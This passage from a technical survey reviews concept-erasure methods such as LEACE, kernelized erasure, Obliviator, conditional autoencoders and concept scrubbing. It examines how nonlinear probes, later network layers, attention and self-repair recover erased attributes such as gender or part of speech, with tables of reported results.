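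The attributes with the largest leakage in CelebA are mostly common ones. Nearly half the faces are smiling, nearly half wear lipstick, and about two in five are male. Many of the attributes at the baseline are rare, and 1,200 training images include only about 25 bald faces. He et al. measured AUROC instead and used far more images, and their MLPs still recovered the erased attributes well on CelebA. They used different models and attributes, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that most of the zero-leakage results come from the measure and the small sample.

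Sycophancy is better evidence of a real difference between concepts, because its baseline is close to those of gender and safety, and the same probe and sample size applied to all three. In the three Qwen models and Gemma-3-4B, LEACE alone reduced the MLP to the baseline. In eight of the other nine models, removing two more directions was enough. Sycophancy differs from the other concepts in that its remaining signal is concentrated in a few directions, which a projection can remove.

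The type of model also appears to matter. Nonlinear probes recovered gender with 71% to 89% accuracy from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, but with only 54% to 72% from the seven Gemma models. The Gemma models may store gender in a more nearly linear form, which LEACE removes. It is equally possible that 200 training steps work poorly for their vectors, because short training is sensitive to the scale of the inputs. The missed signal in Gemma-3-12B makes this second explanation plausible.

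These experiments barely explore differences between layers. Avitan and colleagues used only the middle layer of each language model, and Saillenfest and Lemberger used only BERT's final layer for the biographies. The gap between their gender results could come from the layer, the model, the sample size or the probe's training. Separating these explanations would require applying one well-trained probe to every layer of the same network.

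## Whether erasing against nonlinear probes stops the recovery

Nonlinear probes recover many concepts after linear erasure, so several groups have built erasers that target nonlinear probes. Such an eraser succeeds only if newly trained probes of other types also fail and the edited vectors stay useful for other tasks. The second condition matters because discarding enough of a vector hides any concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that the fewer dimensions their nonlinear eraser kept, the harder a concept was to recover, and that recovery was near random in some settings.

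### Erasing against one kernel

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, extended R-LACE to nonlinear probes. A kernel scores the similarity of two vectors, and this score equals an ordinary dot product between two longer feature vectors, Φ(x)·Φ(x′). A classifier that is linear in Φ(x) can therefore have a curved boundary in x. The eraser works in three steps:

1. Compute 1,024 approximate kernel features for each vector.
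2. Run R-LACE on the features to remove the one direction that best predicts the concept.
3. Train an MLP to map each original vector to a new vector of the same length whose kernel features match the projected ones.

The last step is needed because users want ordinary vectors, not kernel features.

The test used GloVe vectors for 15,000 words, half male-biased and half female-biased. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel, including the linear one, predicted the bias with more than 99% accuracy. After erasure, Ravfogel and colleagues trained new SVMs with various kernels, and an MLP with one hidden layer, on the edited vectors. The table gives these probes' accuracy in percent; chance is 50%. In the columns for particular kernels, a probe with the same type of kernel as the eraser uses different settings, such as another width.

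| Eraser's kernel | SVM with the same kernel and settings | Polynomial SVM | Gaussian SVM | Laplace SVM | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 69 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 97 |
| Equal mix of all kernels | 49 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 97 |

Erasing a concept against one nonlinear kernel protected it from other nonlinear probes no better than linear erasure did. Changing only the constants of a polynomial kernel was enough to bring probe accuracy back to 98%.

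The equal-means theorem explains most of this, because R-LACE at best equalizes the class means of one kernel's features, and other kernels and MLPs use different features.

Erasing with a Gaussian kernel also left the concept recoverable, and an SVM with the same kernel reached 69%. Equal class means in the kernel's full feature space would stop every probe, because two distributions with the same mean there are identical. But the eraser used only 1,024 approximate features, and the projected features generally don't belong to any real vector. The kernel gives every vector a similarity of 1 with itself, so every Φ(x) has length 1, and removing a direction makes it shorter. The MLP in the third step can therefore only approximate the projection.

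Erasure did little damage to the vectors. The correlation between word similarities and human judgements fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. On BERT's biography vectors, Gaussian erasure reduced linear accuracy on profession from 76.9% to 74.2%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that protecting against a diverse set of nonlinear probes was still an open problem.

### Erasing statistical dependence

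Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim for independence between the vector and the concept. Their eraser, Obliviator, trains a small network that turns each vector x into a new vector z. The training minimizes

HSIC(z, S) − a · HSIC(z, x) − b · HSIC(z, x′) − c · HSIC(z, Y)

HSIC is the kernel measure of dependence that Simai and colleagues also use for testing. S is the concept label, x′ is the input to the current round of training, Y is the task label, and a, b and c are weights. The first term removes the concept, and the others favor a z that keeps its relation to the original content. Obliviator drops the last term when no task labels are available. After each round, it computes new features from z that have zero covariance with the concept but correlate with the content to be kept, and uses them as the input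 to the next round.

Unlike kernel erasure, Obliviator measures the concept using kernel features of the vectors it outputs, so it has no projected features to convert back into vectors.

HSIC can be misleadingly low, though. If all vectors shrink towards zero, a Gaussian kernel of fixed width scores every pair as nearly identical, so HSIC approaches zero even though the vectors still hold the same information. Simai and colleagues prove this, and both groups rescale the vectors to a standard length to prevent it.

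Akbari and colleagues measured leakage as the highest accuracy reached by any of ten probes. Three were MLPs with two hidden layers and different random initializations, and seven were Gaussian SVMs with different settings. Obliviator brought this maximum close to the majority baseline on the biographies and on two sets of tweets. The best older eraser in each comparison, which was sometimes nonlinear, left it 8 to 14 points above the baseline.

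The last few points of probe accuracy are the hardest to remove. On BERT's biography vectors, an erasure run without profession labels took about eight minutes, and two thirds of that time went on reducing gender accuracy from 60% to the baseline.

The loss of useful information also grows towards the end of erasure. Simai and colleagues compared Obliviator with their own method on the same vectors. By the time gender accuracy had fallen to about 56%, against a majority baseline of 53.7%, Obliviator had reduced profession accuracy from about 80% to 56% without profession labels and to 61% with them. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment, LEACE lowered task accuracy by only 0.2 points, but an MLP could still recover gender.

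How much erasure reduces task accuracy depends on how strongly the concept and the task are associated. Akbari and colleagues varied this association in tweets represented by DeepMoji vectors. In the "80%" setting, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy (%) as Obliviator, without using sentiment labels, reduced accuracy on race, which was inferred from dialect.

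| Accuracy on race | 50% setting | 60% setting | 70% setting | 80% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75% | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65% | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55% | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Hiding race lowered accuracy on sentiment by less than one point when race and sentiment were not associated, and by almost 15 points in the 80% setting. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of HSIC. But part of the loss would occur even with a perfect estimate. Sentiment alone predicts race correctly four times out of five in the 80% setting, so vectors that are independent of race in that sample cannot keep all their information about sentiment.

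Akbari and colleagues also found that erasure did less damage to vectors from Llama and DeepSeek models than to BERT's. With profession labels, they describe the loss on DeepSeek vectors as mild, and they suggest that the trade-off depends on the model and need not reflect a real link between profession and gender. Simai and colleagues found a larger loss in their comparison, where Obliviator kept at most about 70% accuracy on profession for DeepSeek, down from 84.8% before erasure. The model may well matter, but gender and profession are associated in the biographies themselves, so some of the loss would occur with any model.

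### The conditional autoencoder

Simai and colleagues give the concept its own input. An encoder turns x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from z and the concept label c. The training loss is

(reconstruction error) + λ · HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives gender separately, so z doesn't need to contain it. The reconstruction error pushes z to keep everything else, and the HSIC term pushes gender out of z. The autoencoder trains in one stage, without task labels.

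The theory describes an ideal case in which z is exactly independent of the concept C and the decoder reconstructs x without error. The first step of the argument splits the information in z:

I(X; Z) = I(C; Z) + I(X; Z | C)

This holds because z is computed from x alone. Independence makes the first term zero, which leaves

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

With perfect reconstruction, z and c together determine x, so the last term is zero. The code then holds H(X | C), the most information a perfectly erased vector can keep.

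The theorem therefore guarantees that the ideal eraser removes no more than it has to. Protection against probes comes from exact independence, which the theorem assumes but training on a finite sample may not achieve.

Their model of the data also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in x. The biographies violate this, because some professions are mostly male and others mostly female. Simai and colleagues tested such cases in a simulation with three hidden numbers and a concept that depended on one of them to an adjustable degree. After erasure, an MLP probe stayed at chance on the concept however strong the dependence was. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the third became harder to recover as its link to the concept grew. This loss is expected, because making the representation independent of the concept requires removing the information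 they share.

The main experiments used biography vectors from four language models and probes with five hidden layers. The table compares the erasers at similar levels of gender accuracy. Figures are in percent, and those after erasure are approximate. The majority baseline for gender is 53.7%. Each range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without profession labels.

| Language model | Accuracy on gender after erasure | Accuracy on profession before erasure | After Obliviator | After the conditional autoencoder |
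|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 80.5 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | | 56–65 | 70 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 84.8 | 50–70 | 76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63 | 83.4 | 66–74 | 81 |

The autoencoder kept far more information about profession than Obliviator in most of these comparisons. The Llama result is less impressive than it looks because gender accuracy was still about nine points above the baseline. On BERT, a heavier weight on the HSIC term reduced gender accuracy to 54.7% and profession accuracy to 72.3%. Increasing the weight further hardly reduced gender accuracy.

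Simai and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off, so a typical run would probably do worse than these figures. They selected Obliviator's results the same way, so the comparison between the methods is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

Other types of probe also did poorly at predicting gender from the erased biographies. An MLP with four hidden layers reached 55.6% accuracy, a Gaussian SVM 54.3% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 56.8%. The same three types of probe predicted profession with between 73.3% and 75.4% accuracy.

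The rest of a language model can't use a 512-number code directly. The decoder can turn the code back into a usable vector, but it requires a concept value and the reconstruction is imperfect. In a toxicity experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Simai and colleagues replaced the model's final-layer vectors with decoded ones while it generated text. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the original model finds a text, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Decoding with the original concept value had the same effect, so the cause was reconstruction error, not the change of concept. A code of 2,048 numbers, trained on more positions in the text, reduced perplexity to 10.9. Good results on a separate profession classifier therefore don't show that the rest of a network could use the erased vectors.

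### What near-chance probes prove

The failure of several probes to recover a concept is evidence of erasure, and the evidence is stronger when the probes differ from each other and from the eraser. Kernel erasure failed this test because its apparent protection disappeared when the kernel changed. Obliviator and the conditional autoencoder did much better. Neither was trained against an MLP, SVM or nearest-neighbour probe, yet probes of these types recovered little of the erased concept.

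As a stricter check, Akbari and colleagues trained an MLP with five hidden layers on the erased biographies and measured its accuracy on the same data, which a large network can usually memorise. This accuracy also fell to nearly chance, which suggests that the vectors for men's and women's biographies overlap closely. They also tried random forests, which combine many decision trees, and these recovered less gender information than the ten standard probes.

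An eraser that defeats one type of nonlinear probe can still fail against another. Akbari and colleagues compared Obliviator with a simpler eraser, a network with four hidden layers trained in a single stage. MLP probes stayed at chance on the simpler eraser's output vectors, while a Gaussian SVM reached about 80%. After the vectors were compressed with Obliviator's feature step, the same kind of MLP matched the SVM. Compression cannot add information, so the MLPs had failed only because the uncompressed vectors were hard to train on.

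The autoencoder's results on tweets show a milder version of this problem. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, the nearest-neighbour probe found more than twice as much leakage about dialect as the MLP. On the sentiment tweets, the accuracy of all the extra probes stayed within one point of the 63.1% baseline. Accuracy is a weak measure there, as it was for the rare facial attributes, because one dialect is much more common than the other.

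The HSIC test with shuffled labels found more. Simai and colleagues ran it on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets and rejected independence when a value that high had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Chance alone would therefore produce one rejection in 20 on average.

| Tweets and vectors | 1,000 tweets per sample | 2,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention task, original BERT vectors | 20 of 20 rejected | 20 | 20 |
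| Mention task, erased codes | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment task, original BERT vectors | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sentiment task, erased codes | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The erased codes still depend on dialect, but the test usually fails to detect the dependence in a sample of 2,000. Erasure reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 84 on the mention tweets and at least 67 on the sentiment tweets. An attacker with more data could detect the remaining dependence more reliably, but might still not be able to predict one person's dialect well.

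Attackers may also know how the eraser works. In the toxicity experiment, new probes classified prompts as toxic or non-toxic from Qwen's original vectors with 86.8% accuracy. One edit Simai and colleagues tested gives the toxic vectors the same mean and covariance as the non-toxic ones, which reduced accuracy to 71.3%. But the edit is reversible, and accuracy rose to 84.9% after they applied its inverse. A reversible edit preserves all the Shannon information in a vector, so the lower accuracy reflected only the limits of the probe. The autoencoder's edit has no inverse because it compresses each vector into a smaller code. Accuracy on its output was 77.1%, still above the 71.4% achievable from the prompt's topic alone.

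If the erased vector were exactly independent of the concept, no probe given only that vector could recover the concept, even one built with knowledge of the eraser. Someone who also knows the task label might still recover it, as He and colleagues illustrate with an exclusive-or example. The earlier coordinate that is +1 for female surgeons and male nurses and −1 for everyone else has the same structure. It is fully independent of gender, but anyone who knows the profession can read gender from it. The probes of Akbari and colleagues and of Simai and colleagues were given only the erased vectors, so their near-chance accuracies don't show whether an attacker with the task label would fail.

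Given the results for Obliviator and the autoencoder, an ordinary MLP or SVM trained on similar data without the task label is unlikely to recover much gender information from BERT's erased biography vectors. These results don't refute the conjecture that nondestructive erasure against all nonlinear probes is intractable, because the erased vectors for tweets still depended measurably on the erased concept, and hiding gender in BERT's vectors lowered profession accuracy by at least six points.

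## How later layers of the same network recover an erased concept

Inside a running network, the vectors that an eraser edits go on to the next layer, and later layers can make a concept linearly readable again, much as an MLP probe does. Nobody trains these layers to predict the concept, though, and they process the vectors of all the words in a text together. A direct test of recovery has four steps:

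1. Fit an eraser at layer i and train a new linear probe there to check that the concept is gone.
2. Run the network with the eraser in place and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
3. Train a linear probe for the concept at each later layer j.
4. Compare its accuracy with the majority baseline and with a probe at layer j of the unedited network.

The check in step 1 is essential because many experimenters remove only the single direction that one probe uses. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, did this in small transformers, Mamba models and recurrent networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe at the same layer had accuracy within 0.02 of the original probe's. Jiang explains this with a vector (y, y) that stores the label y twice. Deleting the first number makes a probe that uses it fail, but a new probe can use the second.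 A probe at a later layer would succeed too, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network had recovered information that was never erased.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) reports a direction in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that separates memorised passages from paraphrases the model has not memorised. Projecting it out after layer 4 cut a probe's advantage over a control from 0.643 to 0.161, but the advantage had partly recovered by layer 6. Here too, the later layers may only have amplified the signal that the projection left at layer 4.

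### Part of speech in BERT

In 2020, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase 12 coarse part-of-speech tags from BERT's 12 layers, one layer at a time, and tested how well probes could still predict the tags at the following layers. Always guessing the most common tag would give 31.76% accuracy, and linear probes on the unedited network scored above 80% at every layer when the words were visible. Erasing the tags at one of the first seven layers lowered probe accuracy at the following layers by only 5.72 to 12.69 points, compared with 16.57 to 46.39 points for erasure at a later layer.

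When BERT had to infer a hidden word from its context, probes at all later layers scored only 32.7% to 42.1% after erasure at layer 2. The tags were easier to recover after erasure in the upper layers, the opposite of the pattern for visible words.

A visible word largely determines its own tag. INLP makes the tag linearly unreadable but leaves much of the word's identity in the vector, so later layers can recover the tag from it. When the word is hidden, they have to recover the tag from the surrounding words.

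The eraser's damage to other information may also explain part of the poor recovery. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment at BERT's final layer, where INLP removed 240 directions and LEACE removed 12. BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words fell from 94.12% to 72.95% after INLP and to 90.18% after LEACE. An eraser that removes hundreds of directions can destroy the word identity and context that later layers need. The 2020 figures probably understate how much BERT recovers after a smaller edit, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the probes at later layers.

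Elazar and colleagues also left BERT's special tokens unedited. These mark the start and end of a text, and later layers can use their vectors. This probably matters little here, since a few vectors are unlikely to store a separate tag for every word.

Erasure did the most harm to BERT's word predictions at roughly the same layers where recovery was poor. With visible words, the largest loss was 40.99 points, from erasure at layer 11. With hidden words, erasure did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. This supports the suspicion that the LEACE experiment's peak at layer 11 arose partly because few layers remained to rebuild the tags.

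### Gender in speech recognition models

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, measured what each layer restores on its own in Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, two speech models fine-tuned to transcribe audio. These models split a recording into short time frames and represent each frame as a vector. Krishnan and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer in turn, so that each layer received vectors from which they had just erased the speaker's gender.

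They trained three probes per layer on vectors averaged over time. A linear probe on the layer's input checked whether the erasure had worked, and another on its output measured how much the layer had restored. An MLP on the input measured how much gender information remained in nonlinear form. Where the output probe outperformed the MLP, they attribute the difference to the layer's own capacity.

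The linear input probes performed close to chance, but the early layers restored gender almost completely, and the MLP also detected gender in their inputs. Both effects weakened in later layers, and the last two layers restored nothing. The MLP's result is strong evidence that some gender information remained in nonlinear form in the early layers. The difference in performance between the MLP and the output probe is harder to interpret, because the MLP received one averaged vector while the layer received every frame.

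Krishnan and colleagues probed ten points in each recording to explain why early and late layers differ. In the last four layers of the fine-tuned models, gender was readable only at the first and last points, where it occupied a shared subspace. In earlier layers, it was readable throughout the recording. They conclude that gender is easier to remove from the late layers because it is concentrated there.

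Cumulative erasure could produce the same pattern. LEACE has edited a recording's representation many times by the last layers, and each edit may also have removed some of the information a layer could use to rebuild gender. Erasing gender only at a late layer would separate these explanations. Lack of depth is a possible cause in BERT but not here, because every layer had exactly one layer of processing in which to restore gender.

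The table gives the word error rate, the number of transcription errors as a percentage of the words spoken. Lower is better.

| Test recordings | Wav2Vec2, original | Wav2Vec2, gender erased | HuBERT, original | HuBERT, gender erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 23.96 | 24.18 | 19.23 | 21.57 |
| LibriSpeech | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.07 | 2.90 |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect on transcription as minimal, which is fair for Wav2Vec2, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech. They report no control with random directions, so the extra errors could come from losing gender information or from the edits themselves.

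### Four routes back to a readable concept

In a transformer layer, or block, attention first adds to each position's vector a weighted sum of information from other positions, such as the other words in a sentence. An MLP then processes each position separately. A block can recover an erased concept in several ways, but by the data-processing inequality, it can only recover information that the edited vectors, taken together, still contain.

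| Route | How the concept becomes readable again | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear remnant | An MLP block turns a curved encoding into a linear one | Train an MLP probe on the edited vector, and probe the block before and after its MLP |
| Copying | Attention brings in the concept from positions the eraser did not cover | Edit only one position, then block attention to the others |
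| Recomputation | Later layers infer the concept from correlated features | Hide the correlated feature, or compare inputs that share it |
| Poor generalisation | The eraser misses some of the linear signal on new inputs | Probe the erased layer with a linear classifier trained on fresh data |

The MLP probes on the speech models test the first route but can't rule out recomputation, because an MLP may predict gender from other features of the voice. Comparing visible and hidden words in BERT comes closer to testing recomputation, because hiding a word removes the feature that best predicts its tag.

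Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest evidence for copying in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. They gave BERT sentences with a hidden verb, such as "The boy that holds the keys [hidden] to the movies", and tested whether it preferred "goes" to "go". They then used INLP to erase grammatical number (singular or plural) from either the noun or the hidden verb, one layer at a time.

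Erasing grammatical number from the verb harmed BERT's choice between singular and plural verb forms only in the last few layers, while erasing it from the noun harmed the choice only up to layer 8. A verb that loses its number in an early layer therefore recovers it from elsewhere in the sentence, and the transfer from the noun is complete by about layer 8.

Lasri and colleagues blocked attention between words to study how number information travels from a noun to its verb. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped the verb from attending to the noun over a range of layers, accuracy fell by only about 10%. When they stopped every word from attending to the noun, it fell by up to about 40%, so much of the number information reaches the verb through other words. Editing one word's vector therefore does little to prevent recovery of a concept that has already spread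 to other words in the sentence.

Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT uses different subspaces for number in nouns and verbs. An eraser fitted to verbs did not affect BERT's use of the noun's number, and vice versa. An eraser fitted to one kind of word can therefore fail on another even with unlimited data. This problem is different from the sampling error that makes erasers leak on new biographies or faces.

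### Recovery by attention alone

The newest direct test is *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026), which examines AION-1, a transformer with 12 blocks. For each galaxy, the model receives nine measurements, mostly of brightness, and 576 image patches, for a total of 585 positions. The concept was the galaxy's spatial extent, measured by how much of its light falls outside a small fixed circle. Because this is a number rather than a class, Zhang and colleagues report R², the share of its variation that a linear probe predicts. LEACE also works for numerical concepts, provided the predictor minimises squared error.

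They fitted LEACE to the average of the 585 vectors after block 1 and applied it to each vector. R² for spatial extent fell from 0.903 to 0. After the attention part of block 2, it had risen to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited network. At the end of the network, it was 0.913, compared with 0.936 in the unedited network.

The concept returned before block 2's MLP ran, so the MLP can't have caused this. Sampling error can't explain it either, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser and the probes on the same 54,204 galaxies, and in that sample the averaged vector has no linear signal left to amplify.

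One likely explanation is that the eraser's guarantee covers only the average. Let x_t be the vector at position t and z the spatial extent. After erasure,

Σ Cov(x_t, z) = 0, summed over the positions t

An attention head gives the positions unequal weights a_t, so the sum it computes has covariance

Σ a_t · Cov(x_t, z)

A head's attention-weighted average can still differ between classes after erasure. Suppose one coordinate is +1 at the centre and −1 at the edge of a compact galaxy, and the reverse for an extended one. Its average is 0 for both, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but a head that puts most of its weight on the centre can tell the two galaxies apart. Zhang and colleagues found a head in block 1 that attends mainly to bright patches, but they did not test whether the heads of block 2 recover spatial extent in this way.

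Later layers could also plausibly recompute spatial extent, because it depends on where in the image the light falls and the 576 patch vectors still contain that information after the erasure. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the network rebuilds the erased encoding or forms a new one.

The erased concept became almost fully readable again in AION-1's later layers, but the network did not fully regain its usefulness. Its vectors are used to estimate redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. At the end of the network, a linear probe for redshift had an R² of 0.918 without any edit, 0.865 after the erasure and 0.908 after a control that erased a direction fitted to shuffled labels. The recovered encoding therefore did not fully replace the original, and probing only for the erased concept would not have revealed this.

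### Concept scrubbing

If later layers rebuild a concept, one response is to erase it again at every layer. *LEACE* introduces this as *concept scrubbing*, the procedure that Krishnan and colleagues later used on speech. It processes the network from the first layer to the last:

1. Compute the vectors that enter the current layer.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser to them and apply it at once.
3. Run the layer on the edited vectors to get the input to the next layer, and repeat.

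Fitting all the erasers separately on the unedited network would be simpler, but an edit at one layer changes the vectors at every later one. Suppose a layer's vector consists of two numbers, a and b, and the concept z is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Let a equal z, and let b be +3 or −3 when z is +1 and +1 or −1 when z is −1. The next layer computes a and the absolute value of b, which gives

(z, 2 + z)

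An eraser fitted to this output removes the direction (1, 1), along which the concept moves both numbers. It leaves only their difference, which is always 2. Now suppose someone also erases z from the first layer. LEACE sets a to 0 and leaves b alone, because b averages 0 for both values of z. The next layer's output becomes

(0, 2 + z)

The old eraser still removes only the direction (1, 1), and the difference between the two numbers is now 2 + z, so a linear probe can read the concept perfectly. An eraser fitted to the new output would remove the second number's variation instead, so erasers have to be fitted in layer order.

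This requires either storing every vector of the current layer, which took up to 500 GB in the LEACE experiments, or recomputing the vectors from the start for each layer, which makes the computation time grow with the square of the number of layers.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven language models released in 2023. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) that an automatic tagger had labelled, and tested on the same number of other tokens. The table gives the average number of bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, so lower is better. Random erasure removes random subspaces with as many dimensions as the concept. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an older eraser that makes larger edits than LEACE. The last column is a baseline that uses only how often each token occurs.

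| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
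| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take the large losses as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The comparison with single-layer erasure supports this interpretation, since BERT's performance barely dropped when LEACE edited one of its early layers.

The size of the effect is less certain. After LEACE scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do at least as well as that baseline, so scrubbing must have done other damage. Random erasure is also a lenient control, because a random subspace usually contains less of the vectors' variance than the subspace of a real concept. Jiang's controls for removing single directions included random directions with about the same variance as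 the probe's direction. The scrubbing experiment would benefit from a similar control.

Scrubbing also doesn't stop a layer from using a concept it rebuilds internally. In the speech models, early layers restored gender after LEACE had erased it from their inputs, and they could use it before the next eraser removed it. AION-1 recovered spatial extent between the attention and the MLP of a single block, so erasing only between blocks would let the MLP use the concept in linear form.

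### Self-repair after ablation

*Ablating*, or deleting, an attention head or a neuron often changes the network's output less than expected because later components partly compensate. This *self-repair* is related to the recovery of an erased concept, but it concerns the network's output rather than what a probe can read, and either effect can occur without the other.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) separates two causes with a toy model. An early component produces x, which normally equals the input u, and the output is

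y = x + f(x, u)

where f is a later component. If f always equals −x, the output is zero whether or not someone deletes x. The later component was cancelling the earlier one all along, so there was nothing to repair. If f is 0 as long as x equals u, and u otherwise, then deleting x makes f supply the missing value. Only this second network recovers anything.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. The repair was incomplete and noisy, and sometimes overcompensated for the missing head. They traced part of it to a change in the final normalisation step, which rescales the vector before the model predicts a word, and part to small groups of neurons that counteract earlier components.

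Newer work favours the cancelling explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the measured effect. Instead of simply deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal continuously. A strength λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 contains no information about the answer, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the answer, and fitted a line:

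contribution = own + γ · λ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. For 52 of those 68 it was negative, meaning the component worked against the early neurons. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. If a component had switched on only after a deletion, its contributions would have followed a bent curve instead of a straight line.

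For example, if an early neuron adds 3 to the evidence for an answer and a later one subtracts 1 in response, the total is 2. Deleting the early neuron also removes the subtraction, so the evidence falls by 2 instead of 3. No later component has recovered any information, even though the network seems to have repaired a third of the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 candidates because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of them that works against the early neurons may not be typical. They found that the normalisation step explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is less than Rushing and Nanda's results might suggest, but the task was much narrower.

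Layers often oppose each other in ordinary processing too. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open language models, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated vectors. Stronger contributions were also reversed more strongly. An edit that weakens what one layer writes should therefore also weaken the next layer's opposition to it, which would reduce the edit's effect on the output without restoring the concept.

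*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports regrowth in a network made by merging models. The experimenters erased a component of the activations that arises from interference between the merged models. When they erased it at depth 3 or 8, the network rebuilt it by the output to 100% and 99% of its original size, in nearly the same direction. They had predicted at most 95%. Regrowth fell to 94% after erasure at depth 14 and 84% at depth 20, so they recommend erasing late. However, the component is not a labelled concept, and the later layers still contain the merged weights that first produced it, so it could return even if the erasure had left no trace of it in the activations.

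These mechanisms make amnesic probing harder to interpret. A small change in behaviour after erasure may mean that the network did not use the concept, that later layers rebuilt it, or that components opposing it became inactive. Probing the later layers for the concept can detect rebuilding but cannot distinguish between the other two explanations.

Later layers don't always compensate for erasure. When Jiang used full INLP erasure instead of erasing single directions, two pretrained models that had been fine-tuned on tasks such as bracket tracking lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while erasing random subspaces of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%. In every pretrained model Jiang studied, the layer where erasure did the most damage came several blocks before the layer where the probe was most accurate. On these tasks, later layers could not recover from early erasure.

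These models were small, with 130 to 410 million parameters. None of the 2026 experiments applied LEACE to a labelled concept in a large language model and then probed later layers, so the amount of recovery in current models remains unmeasured.

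## Training new networks on linearly erased data

The later layers of a frozen network were trained before the erasure, so they can recover the concept only if their existing computations happen to work on what remains of it. When a network is trained after the erasure, training can adjust every layer to use whatever remains of the concept, if the concept helps lower the loss. Training an MLP probe does the same on a small scale.

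*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) suggested building concept scrubbing into pretraining or fine-tuning, so that a network would have to learn without linear access to a protected attribute. It left open whether gradient-based training would "circumvent" this constraint by encoding the attribute nonlinearly.

### Images with equal class means

Quirke and Belrose tested the simpler case, in which the eraser edits the data once, before training starts. The erased concept was the class label, which the networks then had to learn. They used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the similar dataset CIFARNet, and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They expected the erasure to slow learning because neural networks tend to learn differences in class means and covariances before subtler ones.

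They trained MLPs, LeNets (small convolutional networks), ConvNeXt V2 (a modern convolutional network) and Swin V2 (an image transformer) from scratch, with five random seeds each. They measured how fast each network learned using Voita and Titov's description length, applied to the whole network instead of a probe. It equals the area under the learning curve, which plots cross-entropy on validation images against the number of training images, so a lower score means faster learning.

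The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 after rescaling every pixel value to mean 0 and variance 1. The erasers in the last three columns also target the covariances.

| Network | Original images | LEACE | Label-free quadratic | Gradient-based quadratic | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
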